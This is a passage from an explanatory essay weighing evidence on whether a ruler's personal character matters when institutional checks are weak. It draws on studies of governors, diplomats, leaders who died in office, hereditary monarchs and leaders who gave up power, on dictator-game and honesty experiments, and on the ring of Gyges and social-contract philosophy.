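| State taxes per person | 3.8% lower | 3.0% lower |
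| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher (not statistically significant) |

Deterrence and competence had effects of about the same size, which would explain why Besley and Case's result faded. By these estimates, governors limited to one term spent almost 5% more than new governors who could run again, but second-term governors at the end of their limit spent less than 1% more. As two-term limits replaced one-term limits, the average difference for all governors who could not run again would have shrunk.

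Re-elected governors may have done better because voters had picked capable people or because a first term had taught them the job. Alt and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and both concern competence rather than good character. Low taxes and spending are also debatable signs of good government, since a governor who closed useful schools would score well. Even a governor in his last term had to deal with courts and a legislature.

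The balance between incentives and selection varies by setting. Alt and colleagues cite research finding that American judges gave harsher sentences where they had to win competitive partisan elections, mainly because their incentives differed. In research on Italian mayors, higher pay improved performance mostly by attracting more competent people.

Weak incentives can help voters judge character, as in the model by Kartik and colleagues. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that term limits do this by making office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide their preferences to keep it. In their model, a two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off.

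### Diplomats and parking fines

Governors and mayors always face some legal constraints, but until 2002 diplomatic immunity protected United Nations diplomats in New York from having to pay parking fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used the diplomats' unpaid fines to study how officials behave when the law does not punish them.

All the diplomats parked in the same city under the same immunity, so local enforcement could not explain differences between them. Those from countries that scored high for corruption in surveys left significantly more fines unpaid. *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of Fisman and Miguel's study, found that these differences persisted over time. Diplomats from countries where the public viewed the United States less favourably also committed significantly more violations.

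In 2002 the authorities gained the power to confiscate violators' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations dropped sharply. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* concludes that norms and enforcement both matter, and that enforcement was particularly important in this setting. In one respect this is a better experiment than Leopold's two reigns, because the diplomats did not choose the new rule. The drop also makes it hard to argue that the offenders could not obey the law or did not understand it.

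The differences before 2002 are harder to interpret. A country's norms are not the same as an individual diplomat's character, and governments that tolerate corruption may send different kinds of people abroad. Diplomats were immune from New York's fines, but their own governments could still discipline them for ignoring the fines. If less corrupt governments were more likely to do so, their diplomats might have paid to protect their careers, even if they respected the rules no more than other diplomats did.

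## Different people in the same office

In the reverse of Leopold's case, the office stays the same and the person in it changes. Changes of ruler are common, but most have causes that could also affect how well the country does. Coups are less likely when the economy is growing, and American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom. If growth picks up after a coup, the new ruler may be the cause, or the economy may be recovering from the slump that brought him to power.

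When a ruler dies of a heart attack or in a plane crash, the timing is random, and the constitution, the army and the ruling party at first stay the same. The successor isn't chosen at random, though, and has usually come up through the same system.

### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, 65 died of natural causes, 12 died in accidents and 28 were assassinated. Jones and Olken left out the assassinations because trouble in the country may have provoked them. They had enough growth data for 57 of the other 77 deaths.

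For each death they compared average growth per person in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year itself. Growth should fall after a good leader dies and rise after a bad one dies, so the average change would reveal little. Jones and Olken asked instead whether growth changed by more than it normally does in that country:

$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{Z}\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2/5}$$

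Here $d_i$ is the change in growth after death $i$, $\sigma_i$ is how much annual growth usually fluctuates in that country, and $Z$ is the number of deaths. If leaders make no difference, $J$ should be about 1. The further it is above 1, the more leaders matter:

$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{(J-1)\,\sigma^2}{5(1-\rho)}}$$

$\theta$ is how much growth changes when leader quality rises by one standard deviation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a leader's quality and his successor's. Jones and Olken assumed that $\rho$ is zero. With growth fluctuating by about 6 points a year, their $J$ of 1.31 gives a $\theta$ of about 1.5 percentage points a year.

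| Leaders who died | Number | $J$ | Effect on annual growth | Chance of such a $J$ if leaders made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 1.5 points | 6% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2.1 points | 2% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | none detected | 46% |

A second test, which ranked each change against changes in other years in the same country, gave similar results. When Jones and Olken pretended that the leaders had died five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes.

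The effect would be larger if successors resembled the leaders they replaced. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the effect would be 2.1 points instead of 1.5. An earlier draft of *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2004) gives the example of Taiwan, where growth hardly changed when Chiang Kai-shek died in 1975 and power passed to his son. That could be because the leader made little difference there or because father and son governed alike.

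Among autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties and undetectable for the 15 who ruled with them. It was also much stronger for autocrats without a legislature. These groups are tiny, but the results are consistent with the sociologist Max Weber's view, which Jones and Olken cite, that individual leaders matter when institutions are weak.

Across all 57 deaths, growth fell by an average of only 0.1 points. We would expect this if successors came from the same pool as the dead leaders, so it doesn't show whether that pool was good or bad. The change was also unrelated to how long the leader had ruled. If power had steadily corrupted these leaders in ways that hurt the economy, growth should have improved most after the longest reigns ended.

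Growth is a narrow measure of how a ruler treats people. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in armed conflict and found none, but wars are so rare that their test could have missed an effect. The clearest policy change was in inflation, which shifted after the deaths of autocrats but not of democrats.

### Easterly's objection

Jones and Olken mostly attribute their result to one person's decisions replacing another's. Easterly objects that an autocrat's death also unsettles everyone around him. His supporters may lose their positions, rivals may bargain for power, and the public may become more willing to revolt. Growth could change for any of these reasons even if the new ruler wanted what the old one did. A death might also hasten a change that was coming anyway.

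Mozambique is one of Jones and Olken's most dramatic examples. Growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized private land, and 2.4% after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Easterly points out that Portuguese settlers fled in 1975, that rebels backed by Rhodesia and South Africa spent years destroying what they could, and that the civil war ended in 1992 after foreign support for the rebels dwindled. Foreign aid also rose enormously after 1987.

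China's growth rose from 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% afterwards. Easterly suggests that the important change may have been in the group that kept the leader in power. Mao's closest allies, the "Gang of Four", fell soon after he died, and later leaders may have answered to a party elite whose position did not depend on any one man. That would have made the leader easier to replace, which on this reading is why China did better.

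Another version of the objection comes from selectorate theory. According to Melnick and colleagues, a new leader has to reward his supporters more generously because they don't yet trust him to keep them in his coalition. A successor with the same values would therefore govern somewhat better at first. That should produce a general improvement after autocrats die, but Jones and Olken found an average rise of only 0.4 points.

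A change of leader sometimes changes the office too. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones 2008) describes a comparison between assassination attempts that killed the leader and attempts that he survived. Countries whose autocrats died became democratic at three times the usual rate. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. An autocrat's character may therefore matter partly because he keeps in place the institutions he rules through.

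Easterly also thinks the effect on growth is too short-lived to explain decades of success like Singapore's. He found that after a leader died, about 65% of the country's deviation from world growth disappeared over the following five years. Easterly later checked whether further changes of leader explained this, and they did not. However, if annual growth fluctuates by 6 points, luck alone moves a five-year average by about 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the leader. Even if every leader's influence were permanent, only about 24% to 38% of the deviation would carry over:

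$$\frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2+2.7^2} \approx 0.24, \qquad \frac{2.1^2}{2.1^2+2.7^2} \approx 0.38$$

The 35% that did carry over falls inside this range, so the fading does not show that leaders' effects are temporary.

The contrast between autocrats and democrats is less certain than the general finding. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, warn that 22 democrats may be too few to detect an effect. By a rough calculation, even if both kinds of leader mattered equally, a gap as large as the one between 1.62 and 1.00 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

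Revisions to the growth data cause a bigger problem. In *Is Newer Better?*, Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2009) compared versions of the Penn World Table, which Jones and Olken used, and found that the results of studies of annual growth are often not robust to revisions in the data. According to Easterly and Pennings, when Johnson and colleagues repeated the test on leaders' deaths with the next version of the table, democratic leaders affected growth and autocratic ones did not. Easterly and Pennings's own estimates also depended on the version of the data. In one version, leaders differed by about 1 point under both systems, and in another by 1.5 points under autocracy and 1 point under democracy. These discrepancies, along with Easterly's finding that growth varies more within autocrats' terms than between them, make modern growth figures weak evidence that individuals matter more in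 autocracies.

### Kings chosen by birth

Hereditary monarchy comes closer to an experiment, because a king's eldest son usually inherited the throne whether or not he was fit to rule. He didn't have to want power or be good at winning it, which removes most of the selection that makes dictators hard to compare with other people.

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2020) used this to study European monarchs from the tenth century to the eighteenth. It relied on ratings by Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who, in the early twentieth century, graded monarchs from what historians had written about them. Of the 331 monarchs in the working paper, 120 were clearly capable, 124 were clearly incapable and 87 were neither, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

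Able monarchs had more successful states, but historians may have called a king able because his reign went well. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding, which affected a king's ability but could not have been influenced by his reign. European royals married their relatives for centuries, and children of closely related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. How inbred an heir was depended on marriages made before he was born, many of them generations earlier.

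The method first predicts each monarch's ability from how closely his parents were related, which is a strong predictor. It then compares the success of states with this predicted ability, ignoring the part of historians' ratings that the parents' relatedness doesn't predict. A king whom historians admired only because the harvests were good gets no credit for them, since the harvests did not affect how closely his parents were related.

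According to the NBER's summary, *Do Leaders Matter?*, a rise of one standard deviation in a monarch's ability improved the state's performance by 0.7 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, that would move a state from the middle of the range to about the 76th percentile. Greater ability also tended to expand a state's territory.

This estimate is valid only if inbreeding harmed states solely through the ruler's ability. Charles II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, shows how this condition could fail. He was sickly and had no children, and his death in 1700 led to a long war over who should succeed him. Spain would have faced that war even if he had governed brilliantly. Marriages between relatives could also bring alliances or inheritances that helped or hurt a state.

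Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a monarch's ability no longer affected how well the state did in reigns where a parliament checked the monarch. Marriage between relatives was especially common among the dynasties of northern Europe, where parliaments grew stronger, so these parliaments may have protected their countries from incompetent kings, though they presumably also limited what a brilliant king could achieve. But countries did not get strong parliaments at random. Those that had them may also have had better officials or richer merchants, which might have helped them get by under an incompetent king even without a parliament.

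Woods graded monarchs on ability, not goodness, so a clever, cruel king could score well. A king who conquered his neighbour's land counts as a success, whatever happened to the people living there. The study shows that a ruler's personal qualities can matter a great deal, but it does not show that kind rulers produced better states, or that most heirs were kind.

### Where the person matters most

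The studies of monarchs and of leaders who died in office both suggest that replacing the ruler makes the most difference where parliaments, parties and voters can do least to stop him, although the second study is fragile. Selectorate theory predicts the same, since a ruler who needs few supporters has the largest discretionary budget.

If the person in office strongly affects results, then results depend more on who rules when constraints are weak, but this does not mean that unconstrained rulers usually govern well. Jones considers it an open question whether leaders ever promote growth or only obstruct it by stealing and making war. If they only obstruct it, the best a ruler can do is avoid harm, and giving him more power adds risk without any economic benefit.

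Neither study measured whether a ruler cared about other people. A ruler who gives up power he could have kept provides more direct evidence, because selectorate theory assumes that all leaders want to stay in office.

### Three men who gave up power

Rulers who let go of power voluntarily may have selfish reasons. Suppose a ruler has a probability $p$ of holding on if he tries. Keeping power is worth $V$ to him, trying and failing costs him $C$, and leaving peacefully is worth $R$. A selfish ruler will leave when

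$$R > pV - (1-p)C$$

If $V$ and $C$ are both 10 and $R$ is 4, he should leave whenever his chance of holding on is below 70%. So a ruler may have left for his own safety even if he would probably have held on. His departure is strong evidence of character only if staying was fairly safe and leaving brought him little.

#### George Washington

In March 1783, as the Revolutionary War was ending, unpaid officers of the American army were discussing whether to defy Congress. Washington, their commander, met them at Newburgh, New York, and persuaded them to remain loyal. In December he resigned his commission and went home to his farm.

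Newburgh is better evidence of Washington's character than his more famous resignation. In March he had an army with a grievance and could have led it. By December, when he resigned, most of the soldiers had gone home, so he had little force left to seize power with. Even in March, his chances of ruling the country were doubtful. The thirteen states guarded their independence and had their own militias, and anyone who took power would have found it hard to pay the army, which Congress could not do.

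Washington also gained from giving up his command. Admirers compared him to Cincinnatus, the Roman who saved his city and returned to his plough, and in 1789 the electors unanimously made him president. He cared intensely about his reputation, but that lasting concern was itself part of his character. Many ambitious generals have preferred power to the good opinion of free citizens. Washington's wish for their respect restrained him because only they could satisfy it, which in Emerson's terms made him dependent on them.

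When Washington left the presidency in 1797, the constitution did not limit how many terms he could serve, and he could probably have won a third. But Congress and the courts constrained the office, so he was not giving up unchecked power. He was also 65, tired of attacks in the press, and had wanted to retire in 1792. Easterly and Pennings suggest that his precedent of leaving after two terms probably spared the country damaging struggles over leadership. The precedent also makes later presidents' departures after two terms weaker evidence of their character, since everyone expected them to leave then.

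Until he died, Washington held nearly unchecked power over the enslaved people he owned at Mount Vernon. While he was president in Philadelphia, he periodically sent some of them out of Pennsylvania so that they could not claim freedom under its law. His will freed those he owned, but only after his wife's death. Citizens could honour or resist him and enslaved people could not, so his restraint towards citizens is poor evidence of how he treated the people he enslaved.

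#### Juan Carlos of Spain

The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, and Juan Carlos became king when Franco died in November 1975. He inherited much wider powers than a modern constitutional monarch has. In 1976 he replaced Franco's last prime minister with Adolfo Suárez, who brought in free elections the following year. The constitution of 1978 left the king with a mostly ceremonial role.

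Self-interest could explain nearly all of this, since Juan Carlos had good reason to give up most of his power if he wanted to keep his crown. Strikes and protests spread in 1976, and Spain could not join the European Community as a dictatorship. He also had warnings in his own family. His grandfather Alfonso XIII had accepted a military dictatorship in 1923 and lost his throne in 1931. His brother-in-law, Constantine II of Greece, had sworn in a military government in 1967, and Greece abolished its monarchy a few years later.

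In February 1981 officers seized the Spanish parliament, some of them claiming to act for the king. He appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to uphold the constitution. This took some courage, but if he had supported the coup, he might have lost the throne when it failed, and perhaps later even if it had succeeded.

Still, Alfonso and Constantine had also wanted to keep their crowns, and under the same pressures they judged differently. Greenstein's test is to consider what other available people would have done. By that test, Juan Carlos seems to have made some difference, since the prime minister he replaced had been much slower to reform. He may have differed from the others more in judgement than in goodness. After he abdicated in 2014, investigators examined his finances, and he paid millions of euros in back taxes. Spanish prosecutors closed their cases in 2022 without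 charging him, partly because he had been immune from prosecution while king.

#### The fourth king of Bhutan

Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan in 1972, at 16. In 1998 he handed daily government to a council of ministers and gave the National Assembly the power to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. He later ordered that a constitution be drafted, announced that elections would follow, and abdicated in favour of his son in December 2006, at 51. Bhutan elected its first National Assembly under the new system in March 2008 and adopted the constitution that July.

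No revolt was forcing the king of Bhutan out. Most of his subjects seem to have trusted him, and many said they would rather keep royal rule. But he argued that a country should not entrust its future to one person chosen by birth, because nobody could guarantee that every king would be good. Madison gave the same reason for not relying on a good king.

Bhutan's king may also have been looking ahead. In neighbouring Nepal, mass protests had forced the king to accept parliamentary government in 1990. A later king took back direct power in 2005 and faced an uprising the next year, and the monarchy was abolished in 2008. By reforming early, Bhutan's king secured a safe retirement, the throne for his son and great prestige for both. Yet he faced little immediate danger and could have left the problem to his successor. His case gives the strongest reason of the three to think that character mattered,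 because the threat to him was the most distant.

His goodwill had limits too. Around 1990, while he still held full power, a campaign against Bhutan's Nepali-speaking minority drove out or frightened away roughly 100,000 people, a large share of the population. The government described many of them as illegal immigrants, and most spent years in refugee camps in Nepal. They could not vote in the 2008 elections, and their absence may have made holding elections less risky for the monarchy.

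## Experiments on people given unaccountable power

Washington, Juan Carlos and the king of Bhutan all had mixed motives for giving up power, and none was a typical person. An experimenter can give power to ordinary people at random and know exactly what each could have done with it. The power is tiny, but the people who receive it did not have to seek or win it.

The simplest experiment of this kind is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who cannot refuse the offer or retaliate. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than 100 published experiments. Dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. About 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything.

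Most people therefore shared something when nothing forced them to, but small changes to the game made them much less generous. In a 2007 version by the economist John List, dictators could also take a dollar of the stranger's money. The share who gave anything fell from 71% to 35%. Engel found no significant effect from adding the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's results and found that it clearly reduced giving. Rulers can almost always take as well as give, so List's version is closer to their situation.

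### When nobody can find out

In most dictator games the players never learn each other's names, but the experimenter knows who gave what. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues suspected that dictators gave money partly to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter, or in the hope of being invited back. They designed a version, published in 1994, in which nobody else could find out how much any particular dictator had given.

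Fourteen students each took an unmarked envelope to the back of a room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve of the envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held only blank slips. Each student kept ten pieces of paper, in any mix of bills and slips, and left the other ten for a stranger in another room, so all the returned envelopes felt equally thick. A stranger who received only blank paper could not tell whether the student had ever had any money.

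Of the 36 students who received money over three sessions, about two thirds left nothing and 84% left a dollar or less. Only two left exactly half. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people are generous mainly because of what they expect from others, and that a private taste for equality matters little. This slightly overstates the result, since about a third of the students left something even though nobody would ever know. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, note that dictators in a similar anonymous experiment still shared money in about 40% of cases. But when Cherry and colleagues made dictators first earn the money by answering exam questions, about 95% of those with full anonymity gave nothing.

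Earning a position has a similar effect. Hoffman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which two people bargained face to face over $14, and one of them could insist on taking $12. When the experimenters chose that person at random, all 12 pairs split the money equally. When that person had won the position in a contest, and the instructions said the winner had earned it, only 4 of 22 pairs did. In the dictator games that Hoffman's team ran, students who had won their role in a current-events quiz gave significantly less than students who had got it by chance. Rulers who fought or campaigned their way to power probably also feel they earned it, so they may be less generous than dictators chosen at random in an experiment.

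### Choosing not to know

People also give less when they can avoid learning how their choice affects someone else. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked dictators to choose between two options, A and B, in one of two games selected by a coin flip.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Dictator $6, stranger $1 | Dictator $6, stranger $5 |
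| Option B | Dictator $5, stranger $5 | Dictator $5, stranger $1 |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74% chose B and gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. Other dictators had to click a button to find out whether their interests conflicted. Clicking was free, but 44% did not click, and only 37% of those whose interests did conflict chose B.

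A dictator who picks A without looking gets $6 and leaves the stranger an average of $3. If he always looked and then chose the option that gave the stranger $5, he would average $5.50, giving up 50 cents so that the stranger gained $2. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

Some of these dictators may not have bothered to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same main title, replaced the button with two folders, one of which revealed the stranger's payoffs, so that looking took no more effort than not looking. They also made the choices anonymous. The share of dictators choosing the fair option was 78% when they knew about the conflict and 22% when they could avoid knowing. The experiment had only 54 students, and each percentage is based on about nine dictators, so the size of the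 drop is very uncertain.

Reviews of many studies confirm the effect but suggest it is smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided the information and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop that Dana and colleagues found. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 45% of participants stayed ignorant across 14 studies, with rates ranging from 16% to 73%. In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to opt out of seeing the information. Some studies found no effect, and Grossman and Hua think that inattention may explain a sizable part of the ignorance.

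Why people avoid the information matters a great deal for a ruler whom nobody can punish. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argue in *What's moral wiggle room?* that the original explanation mixed up several motives, which they separate into fear of looking bad to others, beliefs about what is socially acceptable, and guilt. A ruler can ignore other people's disapproval once he no longer needs or values their opinion, but guilt could still restrain him. Larson and Capra's dictators avoided the information even though nobody could identify them, which suggests that some were protecting their opinion of themselves. But guilt depends on knowing what one has done, and rulers can easily avoid knowing. Leopold never visited the Congo, and officials who fear a ruler may keep bad news from him without being asked.

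Delegating a task to a machine gives people another way to avoid facing what they do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead have a machine report for them by setting its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie, no more than 16% chose full accuracy.

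### Lost wallets

Outside the laboratory, strangers are often surprisingly honest even when they don't have to be. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand 17,303 wallets to staff at banks, hotels, post offices, theatres, police stations and similar places in 40 countries. The assistant said he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. Each wallet was transparent and held a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address.

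Employees wrote to the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing the local equivalent of $13.45. Cohn and colleagues also tried $94.15 in the United States, Britain and Poland, where employees reported 72% of the wallets with that amount and 46% of those without money. Most people who were asked to predict the results, including academic economists, did not expect more money to make people more honest. Fear of being caught does not seem to explain the pattern, which was much the same with or without cameras or witnesses. When the researchers collected some of the reported wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there.

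Part of the reason seems to be concern for the owner. In the same three countries, adding a key to the wallet raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points, although the key was worthless to the employees. Survey respondents also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. That feeling may be why the employees look so much better than Hoffman's students, who were keeping money that an experimenter had handed them. An aversion to theft would restrain a ruler who thinks the treasury belongs to the public, but probably not one who thinks it belongs to him.

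The employees were also at work, where an owner could come back and complain, and looking after lost property may have been part of their job. As Scientific American points out, the study doesn't show what happens to wallets that passers-by find in the street. Reporting rates varied from 14% to 76% between countries, so what people do with a stranger's wallet depends heavily on where they live. Some of the employees who never wrote to the owner may have kept the wallet safe for the owner to collect.

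### Giving some people more power than others

Every dictator in the game has the same power, so the game cannot show whether more power makes people behave worse. In *Does Power Corrupt?*, the psychologist David Kipnis (1972) asked students to manage four workers in another location. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had prepared their output in advance, so every manager saw the same work. Some managers could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while others could only try to persuade them.

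Managers with these powers tried to influence the workers more often and thought less of their work, even though the work was identical. They also credited their own control for the workers' effort and preferred to keep their distance from the workers. However, Kipnis measured attitudes and attempts at influence, and did not give the managers a chance to steal from anyone.

The most famous experiment on power is much less reliable. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned student volunteers at Stanford University to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. He stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive, and for decades textbooks presented this as proof that power makes ordinary people cruel. Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, showed from the archives that the organizers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. Reicher and Haslam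 ran a similar study without this coaching for BBC television in 2001. Their guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. But the guards knew that a large audience would see what they did, which is a strong constraint.

Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, let leaders decide how much they and their followers would be paid. Some options raised the leader's own pay but left the group as a whole with less. In a first study of 478 people, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from.

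A second study, of 240 people, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who scored high on honesty took less at the group's expense at first, but having power still made them take more. If this holds for real rulers, a candidate's honest record before taking office would be a poor guide to his later conduct, even if his honesty was sincere. The study also found that corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone. This result calls for more caution, because findings that link hormones to power have a poor record of replication. In 2015, for example, Ranehill and colleagues tested 200 people and could not reproduce a well-known finding that standing in a powerful pose raises testosterone.

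DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They first measured participants' moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Some participants then wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Afterwards, each participant could take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more improved their own chance of winning a prize but left less for the others.

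People who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, and moral identity made little difference. Among people who had written about power, those with a strong moral identity took about 5.5 points and those with a weak one took about 7.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern. Feeling powerful thus seems to have made character affect behavior more, as one would expect if character matters most where constraints are weak.

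The two studies have conflicting results on how far good character protects people from the effects of power. They measured different traits but, more importantly, participants in the experiment by DeCelles and colleagues only remembered having had power, and then had the same choices as everyone else. The leaders in the study by Bendahan and colleagues could take other people's money, so their behaviour is better evidence about rulers. Neither result is strong enough to settle the matter without large replications.

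### Who wants public office

In all these experiments the researcher decided who got power, whereas real officials first have to want it. Klaas describes die-rolling experiments from two separate studies, one in India, where public jobs appealed to those who cheated, and one in Denmark, where they appealed to the honest students.

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, ran the Indian one in Bangalore. The students rolled in private, so nobody could catch them lying about a single roll, but a total can be suspicious. For 42 honest rolls, the average total and its standard deviation are

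$$42 \times 3.5 = 147, \qquad \sqrt{42 \times \tfrac{35}{12}} \approx 11$$

An honest student would therefore exceed 173 only about once in 100 tries, yet about a third of the students reported totals above that. Hanna and Wang also gave the task to government nurses and found that those who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, so the totals are some evidence of real misconduct. Choosing the applicants with the highest ability would not have made the pool any more honest.

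Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran the Danish study, *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*. They found that dishonest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs, and estimated that higher public salaries would attract more of these students to public jobs. This is consistent with Besley's ratio, in which raising pay worsens the pool of candidates when public spirit is the main attraction.

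Gans-Morse and colleagues, in *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (2021), found that students at two Russian universities who wanted public jobs were less willing to cheat or bribe than those who wanted private ones. Corrupt governments therefore do not always attract dishonest people, though where they do, corruption could sustain itself even after the rules improved. Something besides the general level of corruption must affect who wants public jobs, perhaps which public jobs the students had in mind or what the private sector offered them.

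Wanting a secure government job is also very different from wanting to rule. Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting Preferences for Truth-Telling in a Survey of Politicians*, studied people who had already won power. They asked 816 Spanish mayors to flip a coin in private, and offered those who said they got heads a report that most of the mayors wanted. About 68% said they got heads. If half actually did, about 36% of the mayors who got tails lied (18 of every 50). Mayors who reported heads were also more likely to win the next election, which suggests that elections were not removing the liars. The lie was trivial, and the study had no comparison group of ordinary citizens, so it cannot show that mayors lie more than other people.

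### What the laboratory leaves out

A dictator game usually involves about $10, while a ruler may control billions. Raising the stakes within the range that researchers can afford does not make people much more selfish. A 2019 meta-analysis by Larney, Rotella and Barclay found that players gave away only a slightly smaller share of larger sums, and the wallet study found that people were more honest when there was more to steal. Neither study involved stakes close to losing control of a country. A ruler who has made enemies may also have to choose between staying in power and going to prison, and no experimenter could reproduce that choice.

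Most participants also hold power for less than an afternoon, whereas the decline that Melnick and colleagues found in national leaders took years. An experiment this short can detect an immediate effect of power, such as the contempt Kipnis's managers felt, but it would miss habits that form slowly. It also gives a leader no time to surround himself with flatterers or weaken the people who might stop him.

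Cohn and colleagues note that people in laboratories also generally understand that researchers are observing them. Even in Hoffman's experiment, where the researchers could not identify any individual, the students knew the researchers would count the money afterwards. This knowledge probably makes participants behave better than they would if nobody saw the results. The artificial setting can also make them behave worse, because they may treat the money as points in a game, or do what they think the experimenter wants, as some of the Stanford guards may have done.

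An ethical experiment also cannot let its participants jail or starve anyone. Most of these dictators could at worst leave a stranger with only his fee for turning up. Many people who would do that would never hurt anybody, so the selfish majority in Hoffman's experiment does not show that most people would be cruel rulers. All the participants went back afterwards to lives in which they needed employers, friends and neighbours, so none of the experiments tested a person who no longer needed anyone.

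## Whether decency comes from values or from needing others

No experimenter can make someone invisible or invincible, so philosophers have imagined such a person. Plato gives the best-known example in *The Republic*. Glaucon, one of his characters, describes a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne.

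Glaucon tells the story to illustrate a theory about where justice comes from. Doing wrong benefits the wrongdoer, but suffering wrong hurts more than doing it helps. People who cannot wrong others without risking being wronged themselves therefore agree not to wrong each other. Glaucon calls justice "a mean or compromise" between the best outcome, doing wrong unpunished, and the worst, suffering it without being able to retaliate. A man with the ring gains nothing from this agreement, so Glaucon expects a just man to use it exactly as an unjust man would. He adds that onlookers would think anyone who left the ring unused was an idiot, but would praise him in public for fear of suffering injustice themselves.

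### Justice as a bargain

Thomas Hobbes explained in *Leviathan* (1651) why ordinary people need such an agreement. Even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger, so nobody is safe without peace. Hobbes also considered a man too strong for others to overpower. He derived God's right to rule from God's irresistible power, and wrote that a man with the same power would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit.

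In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, by which he mainly means respect for property and promises. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. Hume thinks people have rules of justice because they find them useful, and we would have no use for rules that held us back from creatures who could never harm us. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, describes the condition for justice that is missing here as a rough equality of power.

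The philosopher David Gauthier turned the idea into a theory of bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose two people can produce 10 units together, while alone the first would have $a$ and the second $b$. The most each can claim is everything except what the other would have alone. If the first receives $x$, each person's concession, as a share of the gain from cooperating, is

$$\frac{(10-b)-x}{10-a-b} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{x-a}{10-a-b}$$

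Gauthier's rule makes the larger of the two concessions as small as possible. In this simple case, that makes the concessions equal, and each person gets what he would have had alone plus half the gain.

| First person alone | Second person alone | Gain from cooperating | First receives | Second receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

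As the first person becomes more self-sufficient, the second gains less from the bargain, and in the last row neither has any reason to bargain. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside this kind of morality.

He thought bargaining had to start from what each person would have if neither had made the other worse off, so the strong could not simply rob the weak. His reason was that people who agree under threat will break the agreement once the threat ends. This gives a ruler who needs willing cooperation a good reason for restraint, but not a ruler who can easily keep up the threat, as Leopold did in the Congo.

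### What the philosophers said in reply

Glaucon does not believe the theory and wants Socrates to refute it, which Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue trying to do. He argues that injustice damages the person who commits it, because his appetites come to rule his reason. The tyrant is worst off, since he can indulge every appetite and so never gets free of any. Socrates concludes that a person should act justly whether or not he has the ring.

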